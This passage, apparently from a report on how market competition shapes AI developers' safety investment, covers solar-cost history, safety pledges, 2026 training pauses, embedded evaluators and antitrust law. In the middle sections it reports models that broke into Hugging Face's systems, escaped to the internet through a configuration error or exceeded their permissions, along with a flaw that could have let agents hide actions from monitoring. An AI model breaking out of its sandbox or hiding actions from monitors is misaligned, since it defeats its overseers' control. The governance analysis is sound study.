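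Electricity from new large solar plants became about 90 percent cheaper between 2010 and 2023, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) reports that since the Paris Agreement, the world's renewable electricity capacity has grown three times as fast as experts expected, and solar capacity seven times as fast. A government that builds solar plants because they are the cheapest option would do so without a treaty, but its emissions fall just as they would if it built them to keep a treaty promise.

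The price of solar panels started falling long before the Paris Agreement of 2015. Japan subsidized rooftop panels in the 1990s, and from 2000 a German law guaranteed the owners of new panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years. Manufacturers, many of them Chinese companies with cheap loans from state banks, built large factories to meet this demand and then undercut one another until several of the biggest went bankrupt. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) attributes about 60 percent of the decline between 1980 and 2012 to government policies that enlarged the market, which gave companies a reason to do research and build bigger factories.

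Competition therefore did much to make solar power cheap, but mostly in markets that governments had created. German households paid high prices for early panels, which helped make panels cheap for Pakistani households today. This is the opposite of leakage, because one country's effort made it cheaper for others to cut emissions, and it required no agreement between them. Germany had a Kyoto target when it passed its law, so Kyoto may deserve some credit for cheap solar power, but nobody has measured how much.

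Climate policy is still necessary even though clean technology is cheap. In 2025 the United States repealed most of its clean-energy subsidies and began to remove its limits on emissions from power plants and cars. Solar panels did not become more expensive to make, and the country was still in the Paris Agreement when it began these changes. Yet its projected emissions for 2030 rose by almost 0.9 billion tonnes compared with the previous government's policies, according to a passage from UNEP's 2026 report in Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows How Killing Progress on Climate Pollution* (2026). This increase, roughly a seventh of the country's current emissions, comes from a change in national law.

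## How frontier developers have treated safety under competition

Frontier developers still decide most of their safety investment independently, so their conduct is the closest thing to direct evidence of how market competition affects AI safety. Since 2023 they have loosened safety promises, sometimes citing their rivals, and OpenAI reportedly broke one. But in 2026 several developers stopped training or delayed a model while competitors carried on.

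### Staff, money and computing power

Developers do not publish safety budgets based on a shared definition, so nobody can rank them by how much they spend on safety. The public figures for 2025 and 2026 cover staff and computing power, and most come from the companies themselves.

In November 2026 Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of others, mostly from teams that make its models more capable. These figures count transfers, so they don't show how large the safety teams were before or what share of the staff they are now. They also combine different kinds of work, such as protecting a model from theft and studying whether it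 deceives its testers.

OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its most capable models adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run them. The percentage applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors, so if that work used a quarter of the company's computing power, monitoring would add 5 percent to the total. The estimate excludes safety research.

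Outsiders cannot always tell whether a safety team still exists. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Less than a year later it disbanded the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, although the team's total use never came close to 20 percent.

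According to Quartz, one of these people said that OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarizes a later New Yorker investigation, which reported that the team received only 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how the promise is read. Suppose it had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and its total had since grown to 250. On the loosest reading, it owed the team 5 units a year. A 2 percent share of the new total would just meet that, while 1 percent would be half of it. On the stricter reading, it owed 20 units a year, and either share would be at most a quarter of that. OpenAI later described the promise as covering AI safety in general, which would let it count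 other teams' work too. A promise that doesn't specify the period or the recipient is very hard to verify, even with full access to the company's records.

Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). By August, at least seven more safety researchers had left (Fortune, 2024). This is good evidence that safety research lost out to other uses of scarce chips inside OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that rivalry was the cause, because a company without competitors would also want to sell products.

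### Shorter tests and a clause about rivals

Developers in a race can save time by shortening safety testing. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. The company was also introducing more automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews. Its safety investment fell if measured by how long it delayed releases for testing. But automated tests may find as many problems in less time, so the shorter reviews don't establish that OpenAI's models became less safe.

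That month OpenAI also revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out its policy on severe risks. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice. The revision added that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

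Before adjusting its requirements under the clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If a rival's unprotected model already explains how to make a weapon, blocking the same answers in a second model protects fewer people. But the clause lets the least careful company set the minimum for the others. Suppose three developers have safeguards that score 80 out of 100, and a fourth releases an equally capable model that scores 40. If the other three had the same clause and judged that its conditions were met, each could drop to 41. The third condition is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the overall risk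 had increased. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause when the policy appeared.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic made a stronger promise than OpenAI and later withdrew it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. The company said this required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer. The promise did not depend on what other developers did, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that it remained in later versions up to February 2026.

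Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced its earlier approach with two lists, one of safeguards that Anthropic plans to put in place whatever its rivals do and one of measures it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The policy attributes the change to "a collective action problem": if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

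An appendix lists the situations in which rivals' behavior affects what Anthropic will do.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
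| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close rival with weak safeguards, the case that matters most in a race. Anthropic has made no commitment to delay in that case. Its position fits a developer in an assurance game. The first commitment resembles the Oxford race model, in which a leader's precautions shrink with its lead. The second may rarely apply unless developers can verify one another's safeguards, because Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

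In a post explaining the revision, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons that have little to do with rivals. The company could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they would help someone make a weapon, and slower laboratory studies ended only after newer models had come out. The American government had also become less interested in safety rules. Some safeguards in the old policy, such as protecting a model against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

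Anthropic emphasized competition more when it spoke to the press. According to Semafor, one executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. They argued that many readers had taken the promise as unconditional, and that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only when others did, it could have said so in 2023. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes outsiders who now regard any developer's safety commitments as worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

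The critics have a strong point about credibility. Anthropic says in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones take over, "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise before keeping it had led to that situation. In the models where one firm's restraint slows its rivals, the firm must be unable to go back on that restraint, and Anthropic showed that it could go back on its own.

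The old policy did, however, change what Anthropic built. The company says it developed better filters against questions about weapons to comply, and introduced the stricter safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. If Anthropic's example caused this, one developer's restraint can spread to its rivals, but they may have been planning such policies anyway.

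The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some cases, to have outside experts review it. In version 3.1, which followed in April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, grades AI companies twice a year. For its July 2026 index, seven researchers and governance experts assessed nine companies using public information and the companies' survey answers. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* lists the index's six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

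*AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), an article in the newspaper Seoul Shinmun, reports the grades an institute gave AI developers for safety. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta received a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company received an A in any category. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were also found to have weakened earlier safety commitments, which the evaluators called "moving the goalposts". The institute feared that this would pressure other companies to lower their standards too.

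The grades are a rough guide to safety investment. They combine the judgments of a few experts, and companies earn credit for disclosing what they do as well as for doing it. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, so the evaluators had less information about them. Mistral said the method did not suit its approach of letting users download and modify its models. The index also covers matters other than safety investment, such as current harms. It is more useful for comparing developers' promises from year to year than for estimating their spending on safety.

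### Pauses and delays in 2026

Several developers held back in the second half of 2026.

| Developer | Trigger | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | A break-in by its own model, and signs of dangerous hacking ability in another | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
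| OpenAI, September | A research model gained access to the internet | Training of its most capable models | At most 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its permissions in tests | The model's public release, planned for October | Open-ended |
| Meta, by September | Safety and security concerns | The launch of a Muse model | Not announced |
| Anthropic, November | None, according to the company | Initial training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

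In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its risk policy.

The two-week pause gave OpenAI time to test its research environments and extend its monitoring. Much of the work on Astra stopped for longer, until it met the new security rules. OpenAI said the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president for research and safety, said staff could not proceed until their work met the requirements, however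 long that took. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted its largest run on 28 August.

In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments to find flaws it could fix. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted at most 11 days. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported later that month that a pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in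 use, but the evaluators have not verified this.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed the launch of Muse AI over safety concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Either decision could have been in the developer's own commercial interest if the product would have failed customers or exposed the company to lawsuits.

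Anthropic's delay in training its next frontier Claude model is the best example of restraint that did not follow an accident. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), it did so to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the decision. The delay did not affect models already on sale. Amodei announced it in an essay that also called for laws to control the pace of AI development, so the company had a reason to show that it would accept some of the burden itself.

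Rivals kept working during these pauses. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, the day before OpenAI resumed training in October, according to 9to5Google, but it must have trained the model earlier, so the announcement doesn't show that Google gained from the pause. Any gain would be in training runs and research that outsiders cannot see. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had acted without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

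### What caused these decisions

Accidents appear to have caused OpenAI's summer and September pauses, since each followed a specific incident that the company named as a reason. This fits the economic models in which developers take care when they expect to bear the losses from an accident themselves.

Other pressures were increasing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of developers whose models had escaped their test environments. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document on how its practices align with a California law and the European Union's AI rules. A company in this position might pause to prevent another accident, reassure customers, or avoid trouble with regulators. Competition may have shortened the pauses, but nobody knows how long OpenAI would have paused without it.

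Researchers lack the kind of comparison group they had in the European carbon market, because there are only a few frontier developers and they all compete with one another. Comparing a developer with its own past is not much better, because its models have become more dangerous and it may need to spend more on safety each year just to keep the risk the same.

The evidence is also selective. Developers announce their pauses, while news of shortened tests and refused requests for chips usually comes from former employees or unnamed sources. Companies may prefer to blame rivals for a weaker policy because this sounds better than saying that the old one would have cost too much. Anthropic's statements about competition are therefore better evidence of how it justifies its choices than of what it would have done without rivals.

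According to Mathur, Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and he put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, that delay would use up half its lead. All the training pauses with a known length were shorter than six weeks, so they show that developers acting alone will give up weeks for safety, but not that any developer would accept a delay long enough to lose its place.

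## Agreements and pledges among frontier developers

Developers have also made promises together, through an industry body and in three agreements with governments.

| Agreement | Parties | Who checks | Safety investment it specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund (2023) | Four developers and private donors | – | More than $10 million for outside research |
| White House commitments (2023) | 7 companies, later 16 | Nobody in particular | Testing and research, with no amounts |
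| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | Nobody in particular | Delay, if risk exceeds a limit that the company sets for itself |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (2026) | 6 companies and the US president | Auditors that each company chooses | Staff, audits and a board committee, with no amounts |

None of these agreements includes a penalty for breaking it, and none sets a common limit on how fast developers may improve their models.

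### The forum, the White House and Seoul

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work together on safety while competing in other areas. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members write guidance on testing, and in 2025 they agreed to warn one another about dangerous abilities and attacks on their models. A member could free-ride by reading the others' warnings and sending few of its own.

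The forum's AI Safety Fund started with more than $10 million, part of it from foundations and private donors. The amount members pooled was tiny compared with the roughly $45 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent on research and development that year. Much of Alphabet's spending had nothing to do with AI, and members also pay for their own safety work, so the fund's size is a poor measure of their total safety investment.

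In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders help test models before release, to protect trained model files from theft, and to report publicly on what their models can do. Nine more companies had joined by mid-2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. On protecting model files, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that guards its models well but publishes nothing about it also scores zero, so the scores are better evidence of limited public disclosure than of broken commitments.

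At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies each agreed to publish a plan defining an intolerable level of risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below that level. This commits them to delay, but each company sets its own threshold and can change it later. Anthropic's 2026 policy does not promise to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment, since that made no exception for rivals.

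Twelve of the 20 companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments published a safety plan. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the plans on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, so a company could keep its Seoul promise to publish a plan and still score only 8 percent. Downs and his co-authors similarly argued that countries often keep treaties because the treaties require so little.

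In August 2025, sixty British lawmakers published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before it published a detailed safety report. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and the lawmakers had no way to enforce them.

### The call to slow down

The early commitments were mostly about how carefully companies build models, not how fast. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a July 2026 open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter placed no obligations on developers, but it urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development.

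Dario Amodei used the same phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous behavior from the weak models of the time. He changed his mind because AI was now speeding up the development of better AI, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

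Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Bank regulators already station supervisors inside banks in this way.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

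Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, not to the second, which would create a common rule. In an example from the law firm Holland & Knight, a developer whose model could break into computer systems at a certain success rate would have to obtain specified safety certifications before going further. Developers could also limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training they do, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need the government's help, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

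Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that developers should pace the frontier, and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry had no need to slow down.

These replies committed the companies to very little. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Holding back finished models would reduce some kinds of misuse but would not pace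 development. It would also hide progress from rivals for longer, which makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) theorizes that one company's example spreads through recruiting. He describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account being believed, but Altman's quick promise is consistent with it.

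### Four layers of control

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. Each company agreed to:

- monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, and make sure they do not hack into other systems;
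- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to get problems fixed;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check the controls as well;
- set up an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes what they reveal.

Under the accord, the companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. But it does not provide for a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

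The accord's four layers do not limit the speed of AI development, so the race in Gan's model continues unchanged. The president would probably not have signed such a limit, since Alberto reports that Trump had rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Leaving it out also allowed Amodei and Zuckerberg to sign the same document, although they disagree about whether the industry should slow down. Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step. In Barrett's terms, it is broad but shallow, because it includes six important companies but requires measures that some of them were already taking.

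### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators had made the most progress of any part of Amodei's plan by December 2026. Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models deceive or work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

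A team from the nonprofit METR has started work inside Anthropic, which announced the arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
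| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI could detect it |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Agreed models, data and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and detailed talks with unapproved staff without OpenAI's knowledge |
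| Publication | Without approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Two reports, from which OpenAI can remove confidential information but not findings it merely dislikes |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work essential to the deal.

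OpenAI's other three assessors have narrower tasks. METR will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings.

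Many safety researchers think OpenAI has not provided the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees at all (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report from Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

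Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sensibly concludes that the program plausibly meets OpenAI's commitment under the accord, which requires only an outside evaluator, but does not meet Altman's pledge. He still welcomes the program, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. OpenAI therefore did follow Anthropic's example, but in a weaker form.

Neither METR's program at Anthropic nor OpenAI's assessment program can yet verify a slowdown. If developers agreed to limit capability research, each would want to know how much computing power its rivals were using for it, but Anthropic gives computing power and training as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish. An evaluator could see the figures and tell rivals only whether the company was within the limit. However, METR's announced task at Anthropic is to assess risks and safety practices,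 OpenAI's assessors are studying alignment and monitoring, and developers have not agreed on a limit for them to check.

### Who controls the findings

Evaluators depend on the companies for access, which gives the companies some influence over what evaluators publish. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in the Indian Express, cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, a few weeks after both had publicly promised evaluators independence. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking for the right to approve whole reports. Both companies fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival.

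Anthropic settled on three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more, can publish without permission, and can publicly dispute any redactions. METR is in the top tier, with similar publishing rights and much wider access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

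Even a formally independent evaluator has a reason to soften its criticism if it depends on developers for future invitations. When METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, they planned to stay two days but needed six because the company's records had gaps. They received a more complete set only on their last visit. They stood by their findings, but said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside evaluators after an accident had influenced what they wrote and what they left out.

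Employees may also become reluctant to talk. OpenAI fired three employees in October, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Both accounts appear in a CNBC story that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

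More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluating AI companies, including broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, another condition is that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture, the consulting company Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, does not meet this condition because the two already run a joint business group. Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation.

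### Money, staff and time

The same partnership involves the largest sum connected with any of these pledges. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. That averages at least $200 million a year from each company, or 20 times the initial size of the Frontier Model Forum's fund. Neither company has made a binding promise to invest this amount, and some of the money could pay for services that Accenture later sells to other customers.

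The nonprofits are much smaller. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. The METR team at Anthropic and the Apollo team at OpenAI have 12 people in total.

The other pledges require safety work without saying how much. A company can satisfy the accord with an internal team of five people or five hundred. No signed agreement commits developers to devote a set share of their budget, staff or computing power to safety research, such as the 25 percent of computing power that the AI Futures Project proposes. Only the Seoul commitments mention giving up a model, and only in an extreme case that each company defines for itself. In Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment, players did best when they negotiated one number that applied to everyone, but developers have not yet proposed one.

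### China outside the club

Amodei's second step covers only companies in democratic countries, and no Chinese company signed the accord. He also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop the unauthorized use of American models to train rival ones, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, wrote that the plan would preserve American dominance and "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

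The criticism is fair of the second step, because a Chinese developer could not join however careful it was. Amodei answers that authoritarian states must not be the first to build the most powerful AI, and that his third step includes China. But the chip controls give Chinese developers no reason to accept a limit, because the controls would apply whether or not they slowed down. In Nordhaus's climate club, by contrast, a country can escape the tariff by joining.

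Chinese companies have also made safety promises. Zhipu AI was among the original signers of the Seoul commitments, and in December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a Chinese set of commitments on testing and transparency. These promises are about as hard to check as the American ones.

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. In his second essay, Amodei praised the channel, which could help each country warn the other about an escaped model. But neither the channel nor the dialogue commits developers in either country to slow down or spend more on safety.

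### Too convenient or too weak

Some critics think developers ask for a slower pace because they benefit from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a race for market share is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that such a company should decide how fast all developers move. Fudenberg and Koh mention a related warning, from Doctorow and Horowitz among others, that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

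The worry about established firms applies more to some measures than to others. If embedded evaluation cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on it, while a newcomer with revenue of $200 million would spend 10 percent. A law could avoid this by covering only the most capable models. Exempting less capable models would also help with a speed limit, which could otherwise keep today's leader in front. When firms pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that has fallen behind keeps racing, while the leader stops at a chosen distance above the safety threshold and waits until either safety or its rival catches up. The voluntary accord places no burden on companies that have not signed it.

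Other critics think the pledges are too weak to matter. METR can publish a damning report on Anthropic, for example, but cannot stop a training run. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has downsides. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

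So far the threat of a penalty has come from governments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in and what the state's attorney general described as dozens of similar incidents.

Amodei has since called for a law himself in a November essay. The law he proposes would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit speed to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and control the pace of frontier AI as a whole. He writes that Anthropic has begun to follow these principles voluntarily. A law would bind rivals that have promised less. It would also answer Karpf's objection if legislators, rather than Anthropic, decided how fast developers could go.

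## Competition law and agreements between rivals

Amodei wants developers to agree on limits to the speed of AI progress, but competition law (antitrust law in the United States) may forbid this. It bars rivals from agreeing to compete less, because customers then usually pay more for worse products. A pact to slow development or set a level of safety spending is an agreement to compete less in one respect, even if its purpose is to prevent a disaster.

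Economic models support both the legal suspicion of agreements between rivals and Amodei's request. In Tsoy's model, travel agencies would halve their safety spending if they could set it jointly. In Gan's model, a joint slowdown cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. American law gives judges little discretion to treat these two kinds of agreement differently.

### The American test

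Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court reads this as banning only unreasonable restraints. As Holland & Knight explains, courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways.

Some agreements between rivals, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, are illegal per se, which means the court does not ask whether they did any harm. Good intentions are no defense, and prosecutors can also bring criminal charges.

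Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court described three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market.
2. The companies show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

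The outcome of a case largely depends on which test the court applies. If four developers agreed to train no model above a certain size for a year, each would hold back a product it could have sold, and a court might call that an output restriction. Holland & Knight think a court would treat developers quite differently if they invested jointly in safety research while each kept its own development timetable.

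Developers could argue that the rule of reason should apply to a pacing agreement. The Supreme Court applied it in 1984 to a college sports association's limits on televised football, even though the limits restricted output, because teams have to agree on some rules before they can sell a sport. The association still lost the case. The argument is weaker for a pacing agreement because developers already sell AI models without one.

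### Why courts resist the safety argument

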